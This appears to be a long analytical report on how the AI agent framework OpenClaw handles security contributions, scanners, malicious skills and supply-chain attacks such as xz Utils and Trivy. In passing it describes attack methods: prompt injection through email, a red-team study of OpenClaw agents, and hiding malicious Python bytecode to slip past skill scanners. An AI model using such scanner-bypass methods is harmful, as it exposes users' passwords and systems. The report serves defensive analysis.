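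A trust boundary defines whether OpenClaw is working as designed, not whether the design is safe for its users. ClawHavoc didn't need a vulnerability in OpenClaw, because its victims installed the skills themselves. A shorter version of the same policy lists prompt injection as out of scope, although a malicious email can do a lot of damage that way. Maintainers may still make OpenClaw more resistant to attacks they don't count as vulnerabilities, but the published total won't reflect those changes.

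Advisories are therefore a poor measure of the problems users have. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) instead examines security concerns on Reddit and in GitHub issues, including unsafe settings and failures in everyday use.

Steinberger is right that severity scores don't show how many people are exposed. In his talk, he described a flaw with the maximum score that affected only devices with reduced permissions, a setup he says people hardly use. But OpenClaw's maintainers both set the boundary and judge reports against it. Outsiders can read only the published advisories, so they can't check whether the project was right to close the other 746 reports.

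The dispute over *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper, is easier to judge. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that they disabled the guardrails, used no sandbox, and gave the agents elevated rights and broad access to commands, then presented the results as what users get by default. The paper has since acknowledged that the guardrails were off.

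His objection is reasonable for the elevated rights and the guardrails, but much weaker for the sandbox, because a user who never changed a setting would also have had it off. OpenClaw's security policy describes running commands directly on the user's machine, with the sandbox off, as "documented default behavior".

### "Nothing is out of scope"

OpenClaw's trust page, which describes its wider security programme, makes broader promises than the security policy:

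| Subject | Security policy, early 2026 | Trust page, 30 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party plugins | A report must show more than malicious behaviour by an installed plugin | In scope |
| ClawHub skills | Not treated as flaws in OpenClaw merely for being malicious | In scope |
| Prompt injection | Out of scope | Among the first risks in the threat model |
| Payment for reports | No bounty and no budget | Possible for some critical and high-severity findings |

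OpenClaw's trust page and the policy differ partly because "scope" on the page means everything the project intends to study and monitor, while in the policy it means what the project will accept as a vulnerability. A project can reasonably study malicious plugins without issuing an advisory for each one, but a reader who sees "Nothing is out of scope" would expect the maintainers to accept a report about a dangerous plugin. ClawHub's November rules are closer to the narrower policy, since they direct reports of flaws in third-party skills and plugins to the publishers.

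The two documents also differ on payment and on the default settings for commands. According to the trust page, OpenClaw denied commands outside the user's list and asked for approval, while the November documentation lists running every command as the default on the user's own machine. Someone who relied on the trust page could leave an agent with far more freedom than they intended.

The trust page sets a target of seven days for fixing a critical flaw, 30 for a high-severity one and 90 for a medium one. The project also promises a first response to critical reports within 24 hours. These targets suit software flaws that the project can repair. A skill that steals passwords has to be removed rather than fixed, and the page sets no separate target for removal.

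### curl's bug bounty

A bug bounty pays people who find vulnerabilities. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving too many worthless AI-generated reports. According to LWN, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had already tried several remedies. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Shaming them publicly helped somewhat.

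OpenClaw's experience suggests that ending payments solves only part of the problem. Its security policy offered no bounty, but the project still received more than a thousand reports in a few months. Steinberger says every CVE against OpenClaw is "a career trophy", so people have a reason to file reports without being paid.

curl also reversed part of its January change. It had moved vulnerability reports to GitHub's advisory system, which Stenberg soon called a mistake. Since 1 March, curl has taken reports through the platform HackerOne again, still without rewards, according to CoClaw.

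OpenClaw gives lower priority to reports that lack steps to reproduce the problem, evidence of its impact or advice on fixing it. This discourages people from just forwarding a scanner's output, but it also lowers the priority of reports from ordinary users who notice something wrong and can't suggest a fix. Steinberger says he would rather read a "slightly broken report with a real reproduction" than a perfectly formatted one with no substance.

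## What upkeep does a volunteer-built security feature bring?

People who report a problem sometimes also offer code to prevent it. A project that accepts the code has to keep it working long after the contributor has moved on. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT considers this a good reason to turn down pull requests, even ones that work. GitHub's summary of his advice says that maintainers who merge a stranger's AI-written code "do the upkeep, forever". Every feature needs upkeep, but a security feature usually needs more than most.

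### Why security features cost more to keep

Attackers adapt to a security feature, so it can stop working even if nobody touches the code. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reported in April that a scan of ClawHub found known malware and a newer generation of more covert attacks. Tencent has an interest in this conclusion because it makes the scanner, but Unit 42 saw something similar in May. Two skills used ClawHavoc's method with a new server and new malware, and a scanner that checked only for the old server's address would have missed them.

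A security check that is too loose lets harm through, often without anyone noticing, while one that is too strict stops people from working. The notes for OpenClaw version 2026.3.31, released at the end of March, list six breaking changes, which can stop existing setups from working (OpenClaw, 2026). Four of them tightened security. The same release fixed a problem caused by an earlier security change, which had cut off programs that connect to OpenClaw without a person at the screen.

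Security code also tends to need a lot of access. A scanner has to open every file in a skill, including files that an attacker designed to crash or mislead it, and a permission check decides what other code may do. A flaw in either is valuable to an attacker. The access can also outlast the feature. Tindle found that every GitHub tool AutoGPT tried and then dropped had left an authorisation behind, and he advises maintainers to review their own authorisations.

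Removing a security feature is awkward because users can't easily tell how many attacks it prevented. Announcing a scanner's removal sounds like weakening security, even if the scanner mostly produced false alarms. Maintainers may therefore keep a weak security check longer than they would a weak calendar feature.

### Single fixes and search rules

A single fix with a good test takes the least work to accept, but related fixes can add up to ongoing work. For example, a request to run a command in OpenClaw can also set environment variables, settings that a program reads when it starts. Some of these can redirect a download or make a program trust an attacker's certificate. Version 2026.3.31 contained three fixes that blocked more of them, and OpenClaw thanked different contributors for each. Together, the fixes form a list of dangerous variables that someone has to extend whenever another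 is found.

A contributor can also offer an OpenGrep rule, which flags code that resembles a known mistake. OpenClaw links each rule to the problem behind it, so a later maintainer can look up why the rule exists. The rule still needs checking when the code changes, because it may stop catching the mistake or start flagging harmless code. A bad rule is easy to delete, since nothing else in the program depends on it.

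### A scanner that OpenClaw merged and then replaced

A new component in the core is a much bigger commitment. In February 2026 OpenClaw merged a scanner from GitHub user abdelsfane. It is unclear whether anyone paid for the work. The scanner searched skills and plugins for dangerous patterns, such as disguised code, cryptocurrency mining and attempts to collect passwords from environment variables. It came out on 7 February, according to HEAL Security's 2026 article on the release, within days of Koi's report on ClawHavoc.

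When the scanner found something dangerous, OpenClaw displayed a warning and continued the installation. It did the same if the scanner crashed. This was deliberate, because the pull request included a test that made a skill scan fail and checked that the installation continued.

Less than two months later, the project treated part of that design as a vulnerability. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) lists every version before 2026.3.31 as affected, because users could still install a plugin when its scan failed to finish. Engineers call this failing open, whereas a check that fails closed blocks the action if it can't finish. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.31* credits the researcher davidluzsilva with the finding and rates it as medium severity, since users still saw a warning. The failure probably made little practical difference, because even a completed scan with a critical finding did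 not block installation.

From version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw blocked the installation in both cases unless the user added an override flag. In *Security Gates With No Keys*, Wu Long reported that OpenClaw then refused a legitimate plugin for launching coding agents because it contained code that starts other programs, and that the override flag didn't work. This is one user's account, but the false alarm is plausible because malware also starts other programs.

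In June, OpenClaw's *2026.6.2* (2026) announced that an "operator install policy" had replaced the scanner's ability to block. This setting lets users supply their own checking program, and OpenClaw's *Skills config* lists it as off by default.

| OpenClaw version | What happened at installation | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.6 (February) | The scanner warned, and the installation continued | The installation also continued if the scan failed |
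| 2026.3.31 (March) | A critical finding or a failed scan blocked the installation | A user reported that OpenClaw blocked a legitimate plugin and the override failed |
| 2026.6.2 (June) | The user's own program decided, if the user had set one up | Some later versions could skip the check |

The June release notes give no reason for the change. One likely reason is in the project's security roadmap. The roadmap called for ClawHub to be the authority on plugins published there, and for the user's copy of OpenClaw to act on ClawHub's findings instead of relying only on local inspection. Plugins from GitHub or a private registry don't pass through ClawHub, and the project was still working out how to scan them.

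Users who had kept the default settings lost the old check, and the new one was off by default. The old check was crude, and OpenClaw could still refuse releases that ClawHub had blocked, but these users were now less protected against plugins from elsewhere.

The replacement soon needed a fix too. OSV's *CVE-2026-62193* (2026) records that plugin installation could skip the policy check in versions from 2026.6.5 until a fix in 2026.6.9. The notes for the March and June changes do not credit the scanner's original author, so other people seem to have done most of this later work.

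### Connecting a scanner without adopting it

A project can also use an outside scanner whose code stays with its original developers. OpenClaw's open-source scanning tool, ClawScan, does this through adapters. An adapter is a small piece of code that starts a scanner, gives it the skill and saves its findings alongside those of the other scanners. The July version had adapters for eight scanners, including ones from Cisco, NVIDIA, Snyk and Tencent, and a guide to adding more.

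In ClawScan, a separate program called the judge issues the verdict, so an outside scanner can't decide the result. An adapter alone doesn't put a scanner into use on ClawHub. Tencent's A.I.G had an adapter in July but wasn't yet in the registry's saved configuration. Maintainers can drop a scanner by removing its name from the configuration, which is far less work than removing a component from the core.

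Outsiders can propose changes to this configuration. Someone who finds a malicious skill that ClawHub missed reports the details privately, then opens a pull request containing only a new configuration file. Once the file passes the maintainers' SkillTrustBench test, they can use the idea without reviewing or maintaining a new scanner.

The adapters need upkeep as well. The A.I.G adapter originally connected to a service, but in version 0.1.2 OpenClaw switched it to a package that runs on the user's own machine. Users had to rename three settings and drop two others. The new version accepts only folders, so anyone who had been giving it single files or web addresses had to switch.

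An adapter can also run correctly but be of little use. ClawScan's VirusTotal adapter looks up one file at a time and skips folders, so it gives no result for a whole skill. OpenClaw's instructions include a test on a skill described as a spreadsheet summariser that also prints every environment variable, which may include passwords. In the sample output, SkillSpector advises caution, while Cisco's scanner reports no findings and rates the skill safe. Maintainers therefore have to check both that a scanner runs and that it detects problems.

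Keeping several scanners running takes ongoing work. By late November, OpenClaw had a test for investigating scans that timed out, including the scan of a skill whose only file was under eight kilobytes. The test scans the skill once, then runs four simultaneous scans of it, and repeats both steps if only the simultaneous scans fail. Each scan can take up to 15 minutes, and the test requires exact versions of Python, Node and several other programs. OpenClaw warns that even if the simultaneous scans failed again, this would not establish the cause.

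### The files that A.I.G skipped

A.I.G comes from a large company with its own security lab, yet ClawHub had to work around a flaw in it. Python translates source code into bytecode, a compiled form that loads faster, and often saves it in a folder called `__pycache__`. Scanners tend to skip bytecode files because they are normally copies of source code the scanner has already read.

OSV's *CVE-2026-84809* (2026) describes how an attacker could put harmless source code next to malicious bytecode in a skill. A.I.G would read the source and report the skill as safe, but the bytecode would run once the skill loaded it. OSV published the record on 2 September with a high severity score of 7.1 out of 10.

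ClawHub responded by rejecting any skill that contains Python files ending in `.pyc`, `.pyo` or `.pyd` before it reaches A.I.G. ClawScan separately checks for packaged bytecode. Rejecting these files is sensible, particularly as SkillSpector can't analyse compiled code either, but it also blocks skills from honest authors. Those who uploaded a `__pycache__` folder by accident can delete it, because Python will recreate it. However, a skill that needs a `.pyd` file, which is a compiled Windows library, can't be on ClawHub at all.

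OpenClaw said the rule would last until Tencent released a fix, and in late November it was still waiting for one. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84809*, which drew on data up to 3 December, listed no fixed version of the flawed package. OSV's record for the larger A.I.G program is also confusing, because it gives 4.5.2 as the fixed version but lists the later 4.6.0 as affected. ClawHub's maintainers therefore have to work out for themselves when they can safely lift the rule.

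Running two more scanners might not have helped, since the same malware could have passed them too. VulnCheck's *agentverus-scanner Companion Code Analysis Bypass via Excluded Python Bytecode* reports the same gap in AgentVerus, which also has a ClawScan adapter and could mark such a skill "CERTIFIED". A third tool, claude-skill-antivirus, read only SKILL.md when scanning a local folder and ignored the scripts, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-84810* (2026).

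### Deciding on a volunteer's scanner

Suppose a volunteer offers OpenClaw a scanner that checks skills on the user's computer before installation. The maintainers have to decide whether to merge it, suggest it as an optional extra or decline it.

The volunteer first decides that the scanner should catch fake prerequisites, the method that Guo and colleagues found in 86% of the real malicious skills they collected. This goal is specific enough to test, unlike "stop malicious skills". ClawHub already looks for these attacks, so the scanner would be most useful for skills from other sources.

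The scanner also needs an owner. The volunteer offers to maintain it for a year, and the maintainers ask who could publish an urgent fix if the volunteer were on holiday. In this example, none of the maintainers who handle security has time.

In the volunteer's tests, the scanner catches 90% of known malicious skills and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. The maintainers add harder cases, including a padded file like the one Unit 42 found, instructions in Chinese, and a skill with malicious bytecode. The scanner misses the bytecode, so the volunteer makes it flag any compiled file it can't read.

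If three skills in every 1,000 are malicious, only about one in 12 of this scanner's alarms will be correct. Someone who installs 20 harmless skills has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming each skill carries the same independent risk. If the scanner also checks updates, a false alarm could keep someone on an old version with a known flaw.

OpenClaw's install policy blocks an installation if the scanner crashes, gives an invalid answer or takes longer than ten seconds, although the user can change the time limit. If the volunteer who built the scanner disappeared and a Python update broke it, its users couldn't install anything until they repaired it or turned it off. That would be annoying, but they would know about the problem. If the policy allowed installations when the scanner failed, they could go for months without protection and not realise it.

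The scanner's access depends on how it connects to OpenClaw. A code plugin would run inside the Gateway and could read every password stored there. A separate program, called through the install policy, receives a description of the skill, the location of its files and only the environment variables that the user has chosen to share. It would normally still run under the user's account, so it could still do damage. OpenClaw refuses to run the program if its file permissions are too loose, since anyone who could replace the file would control what the user installs. The volunteer also wants to upload suspicious skills to a private server for analysis, but the maintainers turn this down because the scanner works without network access.

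The scanner relies on five outside libraries. Any of them could break or receive a malicious update, so the volunteer removes three and pins the other two to exact versions.

Finally, they agree on when and how to retire the scanner. If it goes six months without a needed update, or if its false alarms rise above an agreed limit, OpenClaw will stop recommending it and tell users what to do instead. The volunteer's access to any project accounts will end the same day. This is easier to settle at the start, before anyone has to defend the scanner or apologise for removing it.

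| | Merge into the core | Offer as an optional extra | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the check | Everyone who updates, if it is on by default | People who choose to install it | Nobody, unless the volunteer publishes it alone |
| Who deals with false alarms | OpenClaw's maintainers | Mostly the volunteer | Nobody |
| What happens if the volunteer leaves | Maintainers repair it or remove it publicly | Users have to notice and replace it | Nothing changes |
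| Work for OpenClaw | Fixes, support and testing for every release | Keeping the connection stable and the recommendation current | One careful reply |

Companies already offer optional security plugins for OpenClaw. Adversa AI's *SECURECLAW* describes one that tightens settings, looks for exposed passwords and includes a list of ClawHavoc's server addresses and skill names. Adversa has to update that list as attackers change their methods. It also advertises that the plugin "can't be talked out of protecting you". This is fair with respect to prompt injection, because the plugin's code doesn't follow instructions in web page text, but a malicious plugin in the same Gateway could still change the settings that SecureClaw relies on. Adversa's product page gives the version as 2.0 in one place and 1.1 in another, and offers no independent test of how well the plugin works.

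On these facts, OpenClaw should not merge the volunteer's scanner. Nobody in the project can maintain it, and its 3% false-alarm rate would bother far too many people. It would work better as an optional program, kept in the volunteer's own repository, that users connect through the install policy. The policy setting accepts only one command, so users who already have a checking program would need a small script that runs both.

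Merging the scanner would become reasonable if a maintainer took responsibility for it and its false alarms fell well below 3%. Declining would be better if the scanner caught nothing that ClawHub misses, or if the volunteer insisted on running it inside the Gateway. Either way, the maintainers could add its two or three most precise patterns to ClawHub's own static analysis and credit the volunteer. ClawHub's users would then get much of the benefit, and the project would have only a few rules to maintain.

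## Does accepting volunteers' security work make a project more trustworthy?

A volunteer's scanner can reassure users even if it catches few attacks. Accepting security work can change how safe users think a project is without changing how safe it is, or the reverse. For example, OpenClaw 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code in August 2026 but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register. Someone who heard about the sandbox but never turned it on would feel safer without being better protected.

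Users can also lose confidence in a project while its safety improves. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of OpenClaw users, quotes one who held the project's 14 CVEs against it. But a CVE also shows that somebody looked for flaws and found one, so a project nobody had examined would have none. Users in the study mostly described risk in terms of the files, passwords and networks they let the agent reach when they set it up. That access is a better guide to risk than the number of CVEs, because restricting it limits the damage no matter who wrote the code.

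### More reviewers, faster fixes and new maintainers

OpenClaw's first check for risky instructions in skills was closed-source. It caught real attackers, but OpenClaw concluded that the problem was too new and fast-moving for any one registry to handle, so it invited outsiders to help. The project then switched to a process that includes NVIDIA's open-source scanner and published its scan results for other researchers to use.

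Extra reviewers help most if they know what to look for. Trail of Bits, which audited OpenClaw, quotes a maintainer whose project had already had a security audit and "countless people running AI audits". The firm's engineers, using an OpenAI model, still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. This is weak evidence about volunteers, because Trail of Bits chose which testimonials to publish and its engineers are paid. But the firm's audit of OpenClaw similarly found flaws after hundreds of advisories.

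Volunteers can also speed up repairs by writing the fixes themselves. *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day*, by oolong-tea-2026, describes how a researcher called coygeek filed eight reports against OpenClaw on 19 March 2026, each with a pull request containing a working fix. The post rates all eight bugs 9.0 or higher on a ten-point severity scale, though OpenClaw's maintainers reject most reports that claim critical severity. The reports were on the public issue tracker, but a volunteer who finds a serious flaw should send the report and fix privately.

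Projects now need people to check findings more than they need people to produce them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. A volunteer who tries to reproduce ten findings already in such a queue, and shows that eight are false, saves the maintainers hours, whereas submitting ten more unchecked findings lengthens the queue.

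Some of these volunteers stay with the project. Steinberger had ignored Koc until Koc turned to security. Koc later wrote the rule limiting open pull requests and helped publish the ClawHub scan data, which helped the project much more than a single patch would have. Volunteers also get involved through other work. GitHub reports that Brad Groux, another maintainer, started with an interest in a Microsoft Teams plugin, and that Val Alexander started by answering people's questions in voice chat.

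### Why OpenClaw values a fix above a report

Steinberger argues that the security industry rewards people for disclosing flaws rather than repairing them. A report gives the maintainers more work, while a good fix removes the flaw. In OpenClaw's account of its first months, he writes that "I found and fixed a vulnerability in OpenClaw" should earn more credit than an alarming title on an advisory.

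OpenClaw had asked for fixes from early on. In its February 2026 policy, according to a copy of its security page, it offered no bug bounty and told people that the best way to help was by "sending PRs". By May, it was asking reporters to propose a fix with every report, partly to speed up repairs.

This requirement probably filters out fewer careless reports now that a coding agent can write a plausible fix as easily as a plausible report. Maintainers then have to check both the report and the fix. A fix can also hide the real problem if it blocks the reporter's example but leaves the underlying mistake, which could easily happen with OpenClaw's command checks.

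Steinberger's ranking also undervalues people who find problems nobody else has noticed. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression programs used across Linux. The person who planted it had spent two years sending the project fixes. Freund's report was more valuable than almost any fix, and he didn't need to write a patch because distributions could go back to an older version.

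### The xz Utils backdoor

Lasse Collin had maintained xz for years in his spare time. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* describes slow development and long waits for contributors' patches, which it says is not unusual in open source. Someone using the name Jia Tan offered to help. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code changes to reconstruct what followed.

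| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a harmless first patch |
| February 2022 | Collin accepts a Jia Tan patch that adds checks for missing data |
| April to June 2022 | Two other accounts complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over control |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes to the project directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release and redirects reports from Google's automated bug-finding service |
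| January 2024 | Jia Tan moves the project's website to a service he or she controls |
| 23 and 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan hides the backdoor in test files and publishes version 5.6.0 |
| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.1 with an updated backdoor |
| 28 and 29 March 2024 | Freund alerts Linux distributions privately, then warns the public |

The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on affected servers without logging in. It worked through OpenSSH, which administrators use to control servers remotely and which loaded part of xz on some Linux systems. By the time Freund noticed, the altered versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora.

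The two accounts that pressed Collin were probably fake. One wrote that Collin had "lost interest", and the other suggested that he pass the project on. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his health and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". He had also written that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. The attacker exploited an honest judgement, since Collin did need help and Jia Tan had done useful work.

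Jia Tan's work even looked like security work. The first Jia Tan patch that Collin accepted made the code safer. Jia Tan also handled bug reports, a job many maintainers would gladly give away, which meant that an early warning about the backdoor might go to the attacker. On 28 February 2024, a small typing error disabled xz's check for Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access. The check's test program could no longer run, so xz would always treat Landlock as unavailable.

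OpenClaw has far more maintainers than xz had, and there is no evidence that anyone has tried the same attack there. But it gets thousands of offers of help, many from people known only by a username. A tired maintainer would be most grateful for help with the security queue, which contains flaws that the public doesn't yet know about.

### Copied pull requests and borrowed names

Jia Tan did real work to earn trust, but others have tried to get it by copying. OpenClaw used to display badges that showed how many pull requests it had accepted from each contributor, and maintainers treated a high number as a sign of trust. Koc told GitHub that people began duplicating other contributors' pull requests to raise their own numbers. The maintainers had to work out which version was the original.

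GitHub doesn't report that any of the copiers later submitted malicious code. Some may only have wanted the badge, which could help them get a job. The copying still made the badge less useful to maintainers, and the original authors may have lost credit for their work. Any system that rewards people for reaching a certain count, including ZeroClaw's contributor ranks, gives them a reason to do the same.

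Steinberger also described a company that used an automated pull request to promote its product. The maintainers gave more weight to transcripts and tests as counts of accepted changes became less informative.

An attacker can also impersonate a trusted contributor. According to *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (ramimac, 2026), attackers who had broken into the security scanner Trivy copied an earlier legitimate contribution in March 2026 and put its author's name on their own change. The sender types the author's name on a code change, so the name doesn't prove who wrote it unless a signature supports it.

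### Trivy, a scanner that stole passwords

Trivy searches software for known vulnerabilities and exposed passwords. The company Aqua Security maintains it as an open-source project and sells a commercial product that includes it. Many projects run Trivy automatically whenever their code changes, often on machines that hold publishing keys and cloud passwords.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when somebody used a faulty workflow setting to extract a powerful access token. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4.

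They also changed the two ready-made workflow steps that projects use to install and run Trivy. Users select a version of these steps by a tag, such as 0.34.0, and whoever controls the repository can move a tag to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on one step and all seven on the other. Projects that used those tags ran the attackers' code the next time they scanned, even if they had changed nothing themselves. Pinning the step to a full commit hash prevented this.

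The malicious step collected passwords and keys, sent them to the attackers, and then ran the normal scan. Users saw the results they expected, and those results may well have been accurate, which made the theft harder to notice.

GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the project's own advisory, puts the exposure at about three hours for the malicious release and 12 for the main workflow step. But the attackers still had access, and on 22 March they published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for distributing packaged programs. Jeremy (2026) pointed out on a public security mailing list that neither had a matching release on GitHub. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned anyone who had downloaded the affected versions between 19 March and the early hours of 23 March that their credentials might have been stolen.

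The consequences may have reached AI software. GitLab's references for the Trivy advisory include a March security notice from LiteLLM, a package that programs use to call language models, and a report on an attack on LiteLLM.

Trivy was a well-known tool from a security company with paid staff, so a framework can't avoid this risk by accepting scanners only from professionals. But it can limit what a compromised scanner could steal by running scanners and other automated checks on a machine that holds no publishing keys.

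### Companies that donate scanners and sell security

A company that donates a scanner to a project may want both to make the project safer and to win customers. These aims are often compatible, because a scanner that performs badly in public is poor advertising. But a company that wants customers also has a reason to exaggerate how dangerous skills are and how well its scanner works.

Adversa AI (2026) called itself "the global leader in Agentic AI Security" when it announced SecureClaw, its free security plugin for OpenClaw, and said the plugin covered all ten risks on a standard list for AI agents. A plugin can address all ten risks and still stop few attacks of each kind. AISLE described a security gap "growing faster than the security community is closing it" in a post promoting itself as the largest source of OpenClaw disclosures. The flaws AISLE found were real, but readers can't check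 its claim about the gap from a count of its own disclosures.

The project's leaders have outside interests as well. Jamieson O'Reilly, who leads OpenClaw's security programme, founded the security firm Dvuln and co-founded another, Aether AI. Steinberger runs a team at OpenAI, and ClawHub uses an OpenAI model for its verdicts. OpenClaw's own website states both men's affiliations. These are a reason to want someone else's judgement when OpenClaw chooses between an OpenAI model and a competitor's, though they don't show that either man has made a bad decision.

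ClawHub reduces the conflict by not letting any donated scanner decide a verdict alone. An independent test, such as Guo and colleagues' benchmark, is a better check on a company's claims about its own scanner.

### How people read safety badges

For years, web browsers used a padlock to show that a connection was encrypted, not that the website was honest. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, 2022) surveyed 1,880 people and found that 89% had misconceptions about what the padlock meant. Only 23% to 44% mentioned it when asked to judge a site's trustworthiness, so most people ignored it and many of the rest probably read too much into it.

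People can also assume a badge covers more than its makers checked. *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (2025) tested a password manager in which mathematical proofs covered only some parts. Six of ten participants correctly identified those parts, but three thought the proofs covered the whole program. One explained, "I saw the icon in several places". Ten people are too few to estimate how common this mistake is, but a ClawHub user could make it too, by assuming that a "Pass" for a skill's files also covers the website the skill fetches instructions from.

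Users care who did the checking. In *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), people looked at a Google Maps label that mentioned an "independent security review". Most Android users found this useful and said it increased their trust. Most of the iPhone users asked about such a review worried about the reviewer's ties to the company. The same concern would be reasonable for a scanner from a security vendor.

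Other studies disagree on whether badges raise trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), on automated investment services, cites some studies in which labels had no effect on trust and others in which they increased it. One proposed explanation is that a label helps only up to a certain level of trustworthiness.

Warnings can mislead too. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) cites research in which misunderstandings about browser warnings gave people an illusion of safety. On ClawHub, someone who sees warnings on some skills may assume that the others are safe.

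Even experts can misread GitHub's "Immutable" badge, which appeared beside every tag the Trivy attackers had moved. Aqua thinks the attackers may have moved the tags before locking them. If so, the badge correctly showed that the code could no longer be changed, but that code was malicious.

An agent may choose the software, and agents seem to pay even less attention to evidence of its origin. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked three models to install copies of six research programs. Some copies came with signatures, build records or other evidence of origin, including signatures from the wrong person. The models opened any of this evidence in only nine of 1,920 trials before deciding whether to install. They never ran a command to verify it, and neither did three more capable models in a smaller test.

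The test covered research software that was already on the machine, so agents might behave differently on a public registry. Still, Shan seems right that the program running the model should do the checking. OpenClaw does this when it refuses to download a release that ClawHub has blocked, regardless of the agent's assessment.

There is little direct evidence about OpenClaw's users. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) asked people about perceived risk, distrust and whether they would keep using OpenClaw, but it asked about the product as a whole, not who had built its protections. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) gave ten people a guided security check. Their average score for feeling responsible for security rose from 3.60 to 3.90, a change that three people could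 produce by each raising their answer one point. Nobody appears to have measured whether users trust a framework more because volunteers helped secure it, or whether that trust would be justified.

### Limits on one person's power

Projects often give new contributors rights in stages, as xz did. Jia Tan gained the ability to change the code directly 14 months after submitting a first patch, and added the backdoor more than a year after that. Granting rights gradually deters impatient attackers and gives maintainers time to notice poor work, but it doesn't stop someone who is willing to behave well for two years.

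It is better to give volunteers only the access their tasks require. A volunteer who writes OpenGrep rules doesn't need to publish releases, and nobody should be the only person who receives vulnerability reports. Jia Tan, who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, could change the code, publish releases, control the website and receive bug reports. Splitting these jobs is hard for a project with one maintainer, though, and these projects are the most likely to need help.

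A second person can also approve each release. Steinberger used to publish OpenClaw's releases alone, but he now shares the job with an employee of the OpenClaw Foundation. Each release goes through scripted checks and a sign-off. OpenClaw doesn't say whether both people must approve every release. If each can publish alone, sharing the job gives attackers a second account to steal.

In the xz attack, the published archive contained a malicious script that was missing from the public repository. A second person could have rebuilt the archive from the repository and compared the two. But such archives normally contain some extra files, so the reviewer would have had to open the script and recognise the change. The record also lists Collin as the person who added the change that disabled the Landlock check. According to the timeline, he probably missed the error, which would mean that review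 by a second person had already failed once.

Requiring human approval might have stopped the malicious Trivy release, because the attackers used an automated account to publish it. It wouldn't have stopped them from moving the tags unless the rule also covered tags.

Aqua's commercial version never included the malicious release, because it deliberately lags behind the open-source version and goes through its own security review. Users of the open-source version can get part of this protection by waiting before they update. Waiting a day would have avoided Trivy 0.69.4, but avoiding the first xz backdoor would have taken 33 days, and users would have gone without any security fixes during that time.

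### Openness about reasons, interests and gaps

OpenClaw develops its threat model in public and accepts pull requests to it. The threat model lists the attacks the project expects and its defences against them, so outsiders can challenge the reasoning behind a security feature as well as its code. This helps only if somebody checks the reasoning. When Jia Tan replaced the backdoor files in XZ Utils in March 2024, he publicly explained that the new files would be easier to reproduce, and nobody objected because the explanation sounded sensible.

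Public reasoning is more useful after something goes wrong. The blogger Robert had refused to recommend Trivy until Aqua published a full analysis. Aqua published the detail he wanted 13 days after the attack, and he found it technically rich but thought it still needed to be read critically. Aqua admitted that it had failed to replace all its credentials, which was embarrassing but something users needed to know. Readers can also spot inconsistencies in the analysis. Aqua credits a GitHub feature with protecting the one tag that escaped the attack, but elsewhere says that the attackers had a reason to leave that tag alone.

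OpenClaw should disclose scanner makers' interests beside each scanner's results as well as on its general pages, which takes little effort. A user who knows that a scanner's maker sells a paid version can judge an alarming result more carefully. But disclosure doesn't correct a biased result, and users may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the scanner more, so an independent test is still necessary.

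The most useful remedy may be for a project to state plainly what nobody has checked. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that a catalogue overstates its checks if it presents scanned skills as vetted. OpenClaw came close to doing this when it wrote that users need to trust that skills "have been thoroughly vetted", though its documentation is more careful about what a "Pass" means.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) takes a more modest approach. The library publishes its scan results, 988 findings for 163 skills, and explains that certain rules raise false alarms whenever a skill uses its own API key to call its own service. It also advises users not to install every skill and to read each one before trusting it. This is honest, but it leaves most of the checking to users, many of whom won't do it.

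A badge should also separate claims about a skill's safety from claims about its usefulness. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) proposes certificates for skills that improve an agent's results. The researchers scanned 232 skills and found no relation between how risky the skills for a task looked and how much they helped. One skill for testing computer security contained instructions to guess passwords and collect private keys, although the task required neither. The paper therefore recommends recording the scan separately, with the scanner's version and rules.

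For the office manager's minutes skill, such a notice could read: "Three programs scanned version 1.0 on 12 May. No person has read it. It can read your whole mailbox." This is less reassuring than a green tick but gives the user more information to act on. A registry could test whether people would read the notice, or choose a safer skill because of it, by showing it to some users and the tick to others.

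## Who pays for security work, and who is answerable when it fails?

A registry can tell users that a person has reviewed a contributed tool or skill only if someone pays a reviewer or finds a volunteer. If the reviewer misses malicious code and a user's password is stolen, that user will want to know who is answerable. Six parties could help prevent such a loss, but most of them promise to do less than they could.

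### What each party accepts

| Party | What it can do | What it accepts, or what others ask of it |
|---|---|---|
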